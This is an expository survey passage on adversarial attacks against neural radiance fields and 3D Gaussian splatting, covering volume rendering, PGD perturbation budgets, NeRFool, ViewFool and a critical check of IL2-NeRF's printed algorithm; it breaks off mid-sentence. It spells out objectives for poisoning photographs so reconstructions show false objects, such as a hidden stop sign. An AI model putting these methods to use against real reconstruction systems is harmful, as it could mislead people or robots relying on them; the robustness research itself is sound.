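# Adversarial attacks on neural radiance fields: how photographs from several viewpoints are perturbed to corrupt a 3D scene

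## How a 3D scene is built from photographs, and what an attacker can change

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that gives a colour and a density for each point and viewing direction in a scene. A computer can use these to render the scene from places where no camera stood. The network learns the scene from ordinary photographs, so a person who alters the photographs can alter the scene. In *IPA-NeRF*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made small changes to a NeRF's training photographs of a real road. The trained model then showed a false image in place of a stop sign from one chosen position, while the sign looked normal from other positions.

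Such a change is an adversarial perturbation, an alteration (often too faint for a person to notice) that an attacker computes to make a neural network produce errors. The idea is more than a decade old and developed around image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. An attack on a 3D scene is less direct. Some process turns many photographs into a 3D model, and the harm appears only in an image rendered from that model, perhaps from a viewpoint that nobody photographed. The possible attacks depend largely on how the photographs are turned into the model.

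### From a ray to a pixel

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. To compute one pixel of a new image, the program sends a ray from the camera's centre $o$ through that pixel in direction $d$, so the points on the ray are $r(t)=o+td$. It divides the ray between a near and a far limit into equal bins and draws one random point from each. The network takes each point's position and the ray's direction and returns a density $\sigma_i$ and a colour $c_i$. The density expresses how likely the ray is to end at that point. It is near zero in empty air and high at a wall. Colour may vary with the viewing direction, because a glossy surface looks different from different sides, but density depends only on position, which pushes the network towards a single shape that fits all the photographs.

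The program then adds up the colours along the ray, a procedure called volume rendering:

$$\hat C=\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i,\qquad \alpha_i=1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i},\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\sigma_j\delta_j\Big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next sample and $\alpha_i$ is the share of the arriving light that segment $i$ stops. $T_i$ is the transmittance, the probability that the ray gets as far as sample $i$ without hitting anything. Suppose a ray meets thin grey haze, then a red surface, then a blue wall, with samples 0.1 apart and colours on a scale from 0 to 1:

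| Sample | Density $\sigma$ | $\alpha$ | Transmittance $T$ | Weight $T\alpha$ | Colour (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey haze | 1 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Red surface | 20 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.782 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Blue wall | 50 | 0.993 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 |

The weighted sum is (0.76, 0.14, 0.24), a slightly muddy red. If the red surface's density drops from 20 to 2 and all colours stay the same, its $\alpha$ falls to 0.181, the transmittance at the wall rises to 0.741, and the pixel becomes (0.27, 0.14, 0.73), which is blue. So an attacker can alter a pixel through colour or density, and changing density can expose or hide a whole surface.

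Everything in this sum is differentiable, so calculus gives the effect on the pixel of a small change in any density or colour. Training uses this to fit the network to photographs with known camera positions. At each step, Mildenhall and colleagues render 4,096 randomly chosen pixels and adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared difference from the photographed pixels. One scene took 100,000 to 300,000 steps, or one to two days on a single graphics card. For real scenes, a program called COLMAP estimates the camera positions from the photographs, so altered photographs could in principle make those estimates wrong too. A surface point usually appears in several photographs, and its fitted colour and density are a compromise among them.

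### Three ways from photographs to a scene

The 2020 design is a per-scene NeRF, meaning that its weights describe only one scene and each new scene requires a new training run. Once training ends, the photographs are no longer needed, because the renderer uses only the weights, which take up about 5 MB.

A generalizable NeRF trains on many scenes and then renders a new one from a few photographs, its source views, without further training. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *NeRFool*, which was the first attack on such models, set out the usual pipeline. An image encoder $E$ turns each source view $I_i$ into a map of features, which are lists of numbers describing each part of the picture. To evaluate a 3D point $x$, the program projects $x$ into every source view, that is, it works out where in the photograph the point would appear, and reads off the features there. With $\pi_i$ for the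 projection into view $i$, the network computes

$$(\sigma, c)=f\big(x,\,d,\,\{E(I_i)[\pi_i(x)]\}\big)$$

and volume rendering proceeds as before. IBRNet, a generalizable NeRF that several of the early attacks used, stays even closer to the photographs: it predicts how to blend the colours at the projected spots instead of predicting a colour outright.

3D Gaussian splatting uses no neural network. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, represent the scene as a large collection of semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, opacity and direction-dependent colour. The renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back with the same sum $\sum_i T_i\alpha_i c_i$, except that $\alpha_i$ now depends on an ellipsoid's opacity and the pixel's distance from the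 ellipsoid's centre. Fitting starts from the sparse 3D points produced by camera calibration, and gradient descent adjusts the ellipsoids to match the photographs. Every 100 steps, the program also deletes nearly transparent ellipsoids and, where the position gradients are large, clones small ellipsoids and splits large ones in two. The test scenes ended with one to five million ellipsoids after 35 to 45 minutes of fitting, compared with 48 hours for the NeRF with the best image quality at the time. Because the number of ellipsoids depends on the photographs, so do the memory and time needed for fitting.

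The important difference for an attacker is how a rendered pixel depends on the photographs. In a generalizable NeRF, the source views are inputs to the computation that renders a view, and every step of that computation (encoder, feature lookup, network and volume rendering) is differentiable. Let $L$ measure the harm done to the rendered view. A single backward pass, the operation used to train neural networks, then gives the effect on $L$ of every pixel in every source view.

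A per-scene NeRF offers no such route. Its inputs are coordinates and directions, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and the photographs $I$ affect a rendering only because they shaped the weights $\theta^*$. The gradient has to go through training:

$$\frac{dL}{dI}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dI}$$

The first factor takes little computation. The second is how the final weights would change if a photograph were slightly different, and computing it exactly requires differentiating through all of the hundred thousand or more training steps. Gaussian splatting has the same difficulty, with ellipsoid parameters in place of weights. It also clones and splits ellipsoids during training, and these yes-or-no decisions have no useful derivative.

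In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) allowed that data poisoning might work against per-scene NeRFs, but thought that training a separate network for each scene gives "a degree of protection" in practice. That protection seems to come from the extra work an attack would take, and it does not rule one out. Jiang and colleagues altered the stop sign in a per-scene NeRF in 2024 by changing only its training photographs.

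### Budgets and gradient steps

The attacker looks for a change $\delta_i$ to each photograph, within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. If the budget is set in the maximum norm, written $\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, no colour channel of any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a channel at level 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The limit on each value is tight, but a hundred photographs of 800 by 800 pixels contain 192 million values. Fu and colleagues mostly used a budget of 8, while Jiang and colleagues used 32, about an eighth of the full range, so a fair comparison of their results must account for this difference.

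Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend the budget. The attacker starts from zero or from random noise and repeats

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Each step moves every value a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises $L$, and clipping brings any total change beyond the budget $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. With $\varepsilon=8$ and $\eta=2$, the total change to a channel whose gradient stays positive is 2, 4, 6, then 8, where it remains. The method is named for descent, although the attacker here increases $L$. To approach a chosen image instead, the attacker uses the distance to that image as $L$ and takes steps that lower it. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Horváth and Józsa repeat small sign steps with momentum, which carries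 part of each step over into the next. Fu and colleagues keep the clipping but replace the sign with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable.

An attack can also be limited by area rather than by how much each pixel changes. An adversarial patch covers only a small region of the picture but can use any colours there. People can see it, but an attacker can print it and stick it on a wall, which is hardly possible with a faint pattern spread over a whole photograph.

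### Before training or after it

A test-time attack changes the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the images used to train or fit one. An attacker can use either against a generalizable NeRF, but the test-time attack is much easier. Against a per-scene NeRF or Gaussian splatting, any attack on the photographs is a poisoning attack, because the photographs are used only for fitting. The two kinds of attack are sometimes confused in the literature. For example, Jiang and colleagues describe Fu and colleagues' perturbations as additions to training images, but Fu and colleagues loaded published models that were already trained and perturbed the source views.

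Poisoning leads to a bi-level optimisation, in which the attacker's objective depends on the result of the victim's own training:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta\,\ell(\theta;\,I+\delta)$$

In the inner problem, the victim fits a model to the altered photographs by minimizing the training loss $\ell$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the alterations. Solving this directly would require a complete training run for every outer step. At one day per run, 500 steps would take well over a year, so attackers approximate. Jiang and colleagues interleave the two problems. They train a copy of the half-trained NeRF towards the false image for a few steps, render new training images from the copy, clip these to the budget and resume normal training on them.

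An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack has access to the model's weights and gradients, as PGD requires. A black-box attack lacks this access and may have to rely on the model's outputs for its queries. This distinction is less clear for poisoning, because the victim's weights do not yet exist when the attacker edits the photographs. The attacker can know at most the architecture and training procedure in advance, so in practice they train a substitute model and hope that the victim's model turns out similar.

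### How far an image has moved

Three measures of image quality recur in this literature. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between a rendering and a reference image:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the two images are more alike. A drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. If every channel of every pixel in a photograph changes by 8 levels, the result has a PSNR of 30.1 dB against the original; at 32 levels, it has 18.0 dB. Mildenhall and colleagues' NeRF averaged 31.0 dB on realistic synthetic objects, so a full perturbation at $\varepsilon=8$ adds about as much error to a photograph as a good NeRF makes without an attack.

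SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images $x$ and $y$ in small windows, using their mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ (here $\sigma$ has nothing to do with density):

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+k_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+k_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+k_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+k_2)}$$

The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero, and identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained image network and measures the distance between the resulting features. A lower distance means the images are more alike. The measures can disagree. On real scenes, Mildenhall and colleagues' NeRF scored better than an earlier method, LLFF, on PSNR (26.5 dB against 24.1 dB) but worse on LPIPS (0.250 against 0.212).

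All three metrics average over the image, so they work well for attacks that ruin a whole view but poorly for attacks that change one object. If an attacker erases an object that fills 1% of the picture, with a typical error of 0.3 in those pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1) and none elsewhere, the PSNR is still 30.5 dB. A better measure for such an attack is the distance to the image the attacker wanted. Horváth and Józsa measured theirs this way, against renderings they had edited by hand.

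### What an attacker controls and wants

An attacker may control every photograph. Fu and colleagues describe a tourist attraction whose pictures come from the internet or a third-party supplier. An attacker may also control only some of the photographs, as when a few dishonest contributors upload to the collection Horváth and Józsa describe, which is shared by many users or robots. An attacker can also leave the files alone and change a physical object in the scene, for example by adding a printed patch, which honest photographers then capture in their pictures. Someone with access to the finished model can edit its weights or ellipsoids directly. Horváth and Józsa consider the pixels the most serious point of entry because changing them requires no access to the victim's software.

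Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack tries to degrade the renderings as much as possible, while a targeted attack tries to produce a chosen false image, such as a room with an extra object in it. Some attackers only want a classifier to mislabel the rendered view. Others want to increase the computing time and memory the victim needs, and Gaussian splatting is the natural target for this because its number of ellipsoids can vary.

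Horváth and Józsa discount untargeted attacks because people easily recognise a ruined rendering. This reasoning holds when a person looks at the result, but it is less reassuring when a robot navigates by the reconstruction. It does not apply to someone who perturbs their own photographs to stop others from reconstructing what they show, because that person wants the reconstruction to fail visibly.

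### ViewFool: a NeRF as the attacker's tool

A separate line of work uses a NeRF to attack something else. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, looked for camera positions from which an ordinary, unaltered object fools an image classifier. They trained a NeRF on about a hundred clean photographs of the object, then searched over six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. Their objective was

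$$\max_{p(v)}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda\,H(p(v))$$

where $R(v)$ is the NeRF's rendering from viewpoint $v$, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $H$ the entropy, or spread, of the distribution $p(v)$. The entropy term is there because nobody can hold a camera at an exact position, and because a NeRF's rendering differs a little from the real object. A whole region of bad viewpoints survives both problems better than a single point does.

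Dong and colleagues estimated the search direction from the classifier's outputs on 50 sampled viewpoints at a time, so the attack needs only query access to the classifier. A NeRF is differentiable, but backpropagating through it would have taken more than 300 GB of graphics memory for one 400 by 400 image.

On renderings of 100 synthetic objects, the classifier ResNet-50 was wrong about 19% of the time from natural viewpoints, 54% from viewpoints drawn at random from the permitted range, and 89% from the viewpoints that ViewFool learned. The random result suggests that a fair part of the effect is a general weakness on unusual angles. In the physical test, Dong and colleagues filmed eight real objects near the predicted viewpoints. The classifier failed on 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them, but never on the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every angle.

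Jiang and colleagues list ViewFool among the adversarial attacks on NeRF. Fu and colleagues class it separately because it does not aim to degrade the NeRF's own accuracy. Their division is more useful, since ViewFool alters no photographs and works better the more faithful the NeRF is. It exploits a weakness in image classifiers by finding viewpoints from which they misidentify objects. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on 10,000 images from such viewpoints, and none reached 50% accuracy. Models trained to withstand pixel perturbations also did poorly.

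*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticizes ViewFool for failing to find diverse viewpoints, which is fair because ViewFool describes them all with a single bell-shaped distribution. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues used a mixture of several such distributions and trained classifiers on the viewpoints it produced. They report that various classifiers became significantly more robust, and they present a method that certifies a range of viewpoint changes within which a prediction holds.

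## Damaging the views a generalizable NeRF renders

NeRFool, an untargeted white-box attack that Fu and colleagues published in 2023, perturbs the source views of a trained generalizable NeRF to ruin the pictures it renders. ViewFool, by contrast, leaves the NeRF itself intact.

### Ruining one target view

Suppose the attacker wants to spoil the picture from one particular target view. Usually no photograph exists from there, so the attacker has no correct image to move away from. Fu and colleagues use the model's own rendering from the clean source views instead, and call it the pseudo ground truth. Their objective is

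$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\|\hat C(r,f^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\Delta})-\hat C(r,f^{\mathrm{clean}})\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations $\delta_i$, one for each source view, and $\mathcal R$ is a random sample of the target view's rays. $\hat C$ is the colour that the model renders for a ray, first from the perturbed source views and then from the clean ones. For 500 iterations the attacker applies

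$$\delta_i\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_i+\eta\cdot\mathrm{Adam}(\nabla_{\delta_i}L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

where $L$ is the sum above. With no perturbation at all, the two renderings are identical, so the loss is zero and its gradient is zero too. The attack therefore has to start from random noise. The example commands that Fu and colleagues published with their code use 1,000 iterations and an Adam learning rate of 0.001. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of a level per step, so a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of 8 levels after some thirty steps. Even 500 iterations leave plenty of time to use the whole budget.

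The main tests use LLFF, a set of eight real scenes, including a fern, a room and a dinosaur skeleton, that shares its name with the older rendering method. With IBRNet, four source views and ε = 8, the attack lowered the mean PSNR from 23.73 dB to 13.30 dB. The root-mean-square error in pixel levels is $255\cdot10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$, so it rose from 16.6 to 55.2 levels. The attack changed no value in any source view by more than 8 levels, so the error in the rendering is about seven times the largest error the attacker could put into a photograph.

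For a photograph with ordinary contrast (a standard deviation of 55 levels), a flat image in its average colour would also score 13.3 dB. The attacked renderings still keep some of the scene's structure, since SSIM fell from 0.77 to 0.53 rather than to near zero. Doubling the budget to ε = 16 lowered PSNR by only another 1.3 dB.

The result held up in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*, where Meng, Manicke and colleagues (2025) reran NeRFool on the same scenes with 1,000 iterations and measured 12.61 dB on IBRNet. In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied a related attack, ordinary PGD, to newer feed-forward Gaussian splatting models, and the renderings also collapsed.

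Fu and colleagues attacked two other generalizable NeRFs, GNT and MVSNeRF, at ε = 8. GNT combines the source features with transformers, the attention-based networks used in language models. MVSNeRF compares the source views at a range of candidate depths before it predicts anything, which gives it a more accurate estimate of the scene's geometry.

| Model | PSNR (dB), clean → attacked | SSIM, clean → attacked | LPIPS, clean → attacked |
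|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet | 23.73 → 13.30 | 0.77 → 0.53 | 0.24 → 0.45 |
| GNT | 23.66 → 14.28 | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.36 |
| MVSNeRF | 23.24 → 16.57 | 0.78 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.57 |

Fu and colleagues rank MVSNeRF as the most robust of the three models by PSNR and credit its geometry. But MVSNeRF lost the most SSIM, and its attacked renderings are the furthest from the real photographs on LPIPS. Both metrics are meant to follow human perception more closely than PSNR, which measures average pixel error. These results would fit MVSNeRF having fine-grained errors spread across the whole picture, whereas IBRNet has larger wrong patches but leaves more of the rest intact.

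### Density or colour

A change of 8 levels in the photographs becomes an error of 55 levels in the rendering, and changes in density can explain the increase. In the earlier example of a red surface in front of a blue wall, lowering the red surface's density turned the pixel blue although no colour had changed. If a perturbation can lower a surface's density enough to reveal the one behind it, the resulting error is as large as the colour difference between the two surfaces, regardless of ε.

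Fu and colleagues tested whether this causes the damage. They ran the model on clean source views and then on perturbed ones, saving the density and colour of each sample along the rays both times. They then rendered the scenes using corrupted densities with clean colours, and clean densities with corrupted colours. The values are PSNR in dB.

| Model and scene | Clean | Corrupted density | Corrupted colour | Both corrupted |
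|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet, "room" | 28.68 | 17.56 | 26.74 | 12.96 |
| IBRNet, "fortress" | 28.42 | 16.02 | 27.99 | 13.46 |
| MVSNeRF, "room" | 28.13 | 15.85 | 19.75 | 17.65 |
| MVSNeRF, "fortress" | 28.21 | 17.22 | 15.44 | 15.95 |

On IBRNet the result is lopsided. Averaged over seven scenes, corrupted density costs 8.8 dB and corrupted colour 1.3 dB. (The eighth scene, "leaves", has a colour-only value well above its clean one and identical to the value for the scene printed beside it, so it is probably a misprint.)

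Much of this follows from the way IBRNet blends source colours. Suppose a point lies on a red surface and all four source views show it at level 200 in the red channel. After the attack those four pixels lie between 192 and 208, and so does any weighted average of them, however much the attack changes the blending weights. But a point in mid-air may project onto the red surface in one view, a grey wall in the next and a window in the third, so its blended colour depends heavily on the weights. Mid-air points contribute almost nothing to the pixel when the densities are right but a lot when they are wrong, which is probably why IBRNet lost 11.3 dB on those seven scenes when both factors were corrupted, more than the two separate losses added together.

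In MVSNeRF, which predicts colour directly, corrupting density does only slightly more damage than corrupting colour. Over all eight scenes, corrupted density brought the mean to 16.96 dB and corrupted colour to 17.50 dB. Colour alone did more harm in four scenes, "fern", "flower", "fortress" and "orchids", although the gap was less than 0.2 dB in "fern" and "orchids". Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference between scenes comes from their geometry. "Fortress" is an object on a table, so wrong depth changes the image little, while "room" has furniture at many distances and depends on correct depth. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two scenes selected after the results were known. In the same two scenes, corrupting a single factor did more damage than corrupting both (15.44 dB against 15.95 dB in "fortress", 15.85 dB against 17.65 dB in "room"), so the two kinds of error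 can partly cancel.

Fu and colleagues conclude that perturbations tend to work better through density than through colour. The evidence is strong for IBRNet, but the two are nearly tied for MVSNeRF. The test also uses perturbations that the attacker optimised on the whole rendering, and only afterwards separates the effect of density from that of colour. An attacker who targeted only the colours might find a different perturbation and do better than these figures suggest.

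In *Towards Degradation-Robust Reconstruction in Generalizable NeRF*, Park, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a remedy on the finding. They suggest that degraded source views make the features of a single 3D point vary too much between views, which causes the model to misjudge the geometry. Their add-on module estimates a depth map for each source view and uses these maps to align neighbouring views before extracting features. It improved several models under several kinds of degradation, which gives the idea some support. But they present the link to geometry as a hypothesis and cite Fu and colleagues for it, so it should not count as a second, independent finding.

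### More source views, and fine-tuning

Fu and colleagues also claim that a model becomes more vulnerable when it uses more source views, because the attacker then has more pixels to alter. On the LLFF scenes, the attack at ε = 8 lowered IBRNet's PSNR by 10.43 dB with four source views and by 12.27 dB with ten.

A larger drop can come from a worse attacked rendering or from a better clean one. Going from four views to ten lowered the attacked model's score by 0.44 dB, from 13.30 dB to 12.86 dB, and raised the clean score by 1.40 dB, from 23.73 dB to 25.13 dB. The better clean rendering therefore accounts for most of the 1.84 dB by which the drop grew. The attacked error rose from 55 to 58 levels. On the other two test sets, NeRF Synthetic and DeepVoxels, the trend breaks at six views. The evidence supports the claim that extra source views improve the clean rendering and give no protection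 against an attacker who can perturb all of them, which is weaker than the claim Fu and colleagues make. A contributor who supplies two photographs out of ten is in a weaker position than the attacker in these tests.

Fine-tuning raises a similar question. Users of a generalizable NeRF sometimes train it further on the photographs of one scene, to get sharper renderings of that scene. The fine-tuned model still reads the source views each time it renders, so it does not become independent of them in the way that a per-scene NeRF does. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned IBRNet and GNT on clean photographs and then attacked them with four source views and ε = 8. These are means over the eight LLFF scenes:

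| Model | Clean, before → after fine-tuning (dB) | Attacked, before → after fine-tuning (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| IBRNet | 23.73 → 26.05 | 13.30 → 12.56 |
| GNT | 23.66 → 27.35 | 14.28 → 12.40 |

Here the attacked renderings do get worse, by 0.7 dB on IBRNet and 1.9 dB on GNT, although again most of the larger drop comes from the higher clean score. IBRNet's attacked score fell in seven of the eight scenes and rose by about 1 dB in the dinosaur scene, "trex". The falls in "fern" and "room" were only 0.09 dB.

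Fu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned network overfits, relying on details of that one scene's clean photographs that are easy to disturb. They did not test this directly, but fine-tuning on perturbed source views gave much better scores against the same attack. For IBRNet, the robustness lost by fine-tuning seems to matter little in practice, since a picture at 13 dB is already ruined.

### From one target view to all of them

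A perturbation made for one target view can ruin that view but leave others nearly normal, which is a weakness because the user chooses which view to render. Fu and colleagues optimised perturbations for a central view of each scene and then rendered other views from the same altered photographs. On IBRNet, the mean PSNR of these other views was 23.36 dB, only 0.37 dB below the clean score. On GNT it was 21.92 dB, a loss of 1.74 dB.

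A perturbation optimised for one target view transfers poorly to another, even though the surfaces visible from the two positions are largely the same and a surface point projects onto the same source pixels from either position. Fu and colleagues explain that the rays from one target view pass through only a limited set of 3D points, and the optimisation does not cover the rest. The way the model reads its features suggests how this works. With four source views, the network judges each 3D point from four sets of features, one from each place where the point projects. On a real surface the four sets match. To create a false surface in mid-air, the attacker has to make four sets match even though they show different things. Rays from another position cross the empty space at other points, which combine the source pixels in ways the perturbation was not tuned for, so most of the false surfaces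 disappear.

NeRFool+, the extended attack, spreads the optimisation over many target views. At each iteration the attacker picks two known camera poses at random and places a virtual camera on the straight line between them. Its orientation is set by spherical linear interpolation, which turns the camera along the shortest arc. The clean model then renders a pseudo ground truth from this new pose. Fu and colleagues prefer interpolation to random positions on a hemisphere around the scene because a new scene has no obvious boundary, while the known cameras already define a sensible range.

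The second addition follows from the result on density. The attacker also maximises the error in depth:

$$L_{\mathrm{depth}}=\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\|\hat D(r,f^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\Delta})-F_D\big(\hat C(r,f^{\mathrm{clean}})\big)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \hat D(r,f)=\int_{t_n}^{t_f}T(t)\,\sigma(r(t))\,t\,dt$$

$\hat D$ is the average distance at which the ray stops, weighted as colour is in volume rendering, and $t_n$ and $t_f$ are the ray's near and far limits. $F_D$ is a separate, pretrained network that estimates depth from a single picture. The attacker applies it to the clean rendering.

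With one set of altered photographs for all target views and ε = 8, the mean over the eight scenes was 13.69 dB on IBRNet, 14.22 dB on GNT and 16.11 dB on MVSNeRF. The attacks on single views had reached 13.30, 14.28 and 16.57 dB. The shared perturbation did slightly more damage on GNT and MVSNeRF, although one that has to work for every target view should do somewhat less than one made for a single view. The added depth term may partly explain this. The source views were also chosen differently. For NeRFool+, Fu and colleagues drew one set at random from the views near the scene's centre and kept it for all target views, whereas in the earlier tests the selection depended on the target view. The clean scores they print next to the NeRFool+ results are those from the earlier tests, so how well the models render from the fixed set without an attack is unknown. Some of the 10 dB drop on IBRNet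 may come from less suitable source views, though probably not most of it.

The evidence for the depth term is limited. Fu and colleagues report that target views at the edge of the sampled range are the hardest to damage, because few of the interpolated cameras cover the same 3D points, and that the depth term helps there. Their only figure for this is an additional loss of 1.92 dB for such views on "fern". NeRFool+ damaged that scene least on IBRNet at ε = 8 (17.13 dB, against 14.02 dB for the attack on single views), so the attack had the most room to improve there.

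### A limit on the whole perturbation

NeRFool limits the change to each pixel value separately. Meng and colleagues proposed IL2-NeRF, an attack that is supposed to limit the overall size of the perturbation, measured by its L2 norm $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}$. They argue that an L2 limit produces smooth changes over the whole image, while a maximum-norm limit favours changes to isolated pixels. If anything, the definitions suggest the opposite, because a maximum-norm limit forbids a large change to any single pixel, while an L2 limit allows the attacker to concentrate the entire perturbation on one.

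They ran both attacks for 1,000 iterations with four source views. The mean PSNR on the LLFF scenes was as follows, with the GNT results at intermediate budgets taken from their *Supplementary Material for Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs* (2025):

| Attack | ε | IBRNet (dB) | GNT (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeRFool | 8 | 12.61 | 13.87 |
| IL2-NeRF | 8 | 21.92 | 21.74 |
| IL2-NeRF | 16 | 20.41 | 20.31 |
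| IL2-NeRF | 64 | 15.93 | 16.56 |
| IL2-NeRF | 128 | 13.95 | 14.59 |
| IL2-NeRF | 256 | 12.23 | 12.47 |

At ε = 256, IL2-NeRF did more damage on average than NeRFool at ε = 8, and the same was true on DeepVoxels and NeRF Synthetic. Meng and colleagues take this as proof that L2 attacks can surpass attacks in the maximum norm. They note that the two ε values are not comparable, and that an L2 norm of 256 spread over a whole image is a small change per pixel. The argument is sound if the attack keeps the L2 norm below 256.

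The algorithm as printed does not. To enforce an L2 limit, an attacker shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows too long:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta\cdot\min\big(1,\ \varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2\big)$$

The printed algorithm instead clips every element to the range from −ε to ε, which is the rule for the maximum norm. A photograph of 800 by 800 pixels has 1.92 million values, so this clipping allows an L2 norm of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{1{,}920{,}000}$, or about 1,386 times the stated limit. The algorithm exceeds the limit even before its first step, because it starts by drawing each value uniformly between −ε and ε, which produces noise with an L2 norm of roughly 800ε.

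The two lines before the clipping are also strange. One divides the gradient by its L2 norm and then takes the sign, but dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so this is the ordinary PGD step. The other adds the L2 norm of that step to the perturbation. Taken literally, this adds a single positive number to every value, brightening them all by the same amount whatever the gradient was. Meng and colleagues presumably meant to normalise the step, as the accompanying text describes.

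They also do not state the unit of ε, and the possible readings differ greatly for the 800 by 800 photograph. If ε is in levels and the change was correctly projected, ε = 256 allows a root-mean-square change of 0.18 levels. In a file that stores only whole levels, at most 65,536 of the 1.92 million values could change. It would be very surprising if such a small attack did as much damage as NeRFool. If ε is in levels and the clipping works as printed, ε = 256 sets no limit, because no value can change by more than 255. If a true L2 limit applies and values are on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 256 allows a root-mean-square change of 47 levels, about six times the most that NeRFool may use.

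If IL2-NeRF had clipped each element at 8 levels, it should have done about as well at ε = 8 as NeRFool did with the same limit, but it was 9 dB weaker. The experiments may therefore have differed from the printed steps, and checking the released code could settle this.

In the learning-rate test, with ε = 128, the default rate of 1 gave 13.95 dB on IBRNet. Rates of 0.05 and 0.1 both gave about 10.47 dB, a stronger attack than the headline result with half its budget. Meng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the test supports a learning rate of 1 or more. They also tried 0.001, which gave around 10 dB in seven scenes but left "room" almost intact at 25.50 dB. They divide the learning rate by 255 to get the step size, so at 0.001 a plain sign step could change a value by at most a thousandth of a level, and 1,000 steps could change it by at most one level. If the update was the plain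 sign step, nearly all the damage in that run must have come from the random starting noise. Meng and colleagues do not report a run with the noise and no gradient steps, which would show how much the optimisation contributes.

The IL2-NeRF paper also does not measure the size of the perturbations. Its table of average L2 distances, in which lower values are supposed to be better for the attacker, compares the rendered pictures with the real photographs. These distances are equivalent to PSNR. For a picture of 1,008 by 756 pixels, a common size for these scenes, 12.61 dB corresponds to a distance of about 354, and the table gives 361 for NeRFool. A low distance therefore means a weak attack. The supplement shows perturbed source views side by side, and those from IL2-NeRF look smoother than NeRFool's, but both are at ε = 8, where IL2-NeRF does hardly any damage.

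In *3D Security Alert*, a guest post on a news site about radiance fields, Meng describes IL2-NeRF's perturbation as "well below perceptible thresholds" and warns of changes to a single source image. The IL2-NeRF experiments, however, perturbed all four source views, and matching NeRFool's results required ε between 128 and 256. NeRFool's limit of 8 levels is easier to check, because anyone can measure it in the altered files. Until someone measures IL2-NeRF's altered photographs, there is little evidence that it is a stronger or less visible attack than NeRFool.

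Meng and colleagues present a weighted sum of eight losses as a main novelty of their attack, covering colour, density, several properties of depth, and agreement between views. According to the supplement, however, the main results used only the two colour losses that NeRFool also used, with the other weights set to zero. Adding the density and depth terms weakened the attack considerably. At ε = 256, IBRNet's mean PSNR was 20.30 dB with these terms and 12.23 dB without them. This result is useful regardless of the norm, but it seems to conflict with NeRFool+, where a depth term helped. A possible reason is that a wrong density matters only where it changes the picture, and the colour loss already directs the attack to those places. A depth term would then mostly add errors that don't show in the picture, except at the edge of the sampled views, where the colour loss has provided little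 guidance.

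## Inserting or removing a chosen object

Horváth and Józsa designed a white-box, test-time attack on a pretrained IBRNet. They wanted the rendering to look believable but contain something false, whereas NeRFool ruins the rendering.

### From an edited rendering back to the photographs

The attacker renders the target view from clean source views, then edits the image by hand to show the desired scene. Horváth and Józsa changed the shape of an object in an image of a fern, replaced an object with background in an image of orchids, and added an object to a room. They acknowledge that hand editing can leave unnaturally hard edges and that other people would have chosen different edits.

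The edited picture $C^*$ is now the goal, and the attacker changes the source views until the model renders it. If $A$ is the set of source views under the attacker's control, the problem can be written as

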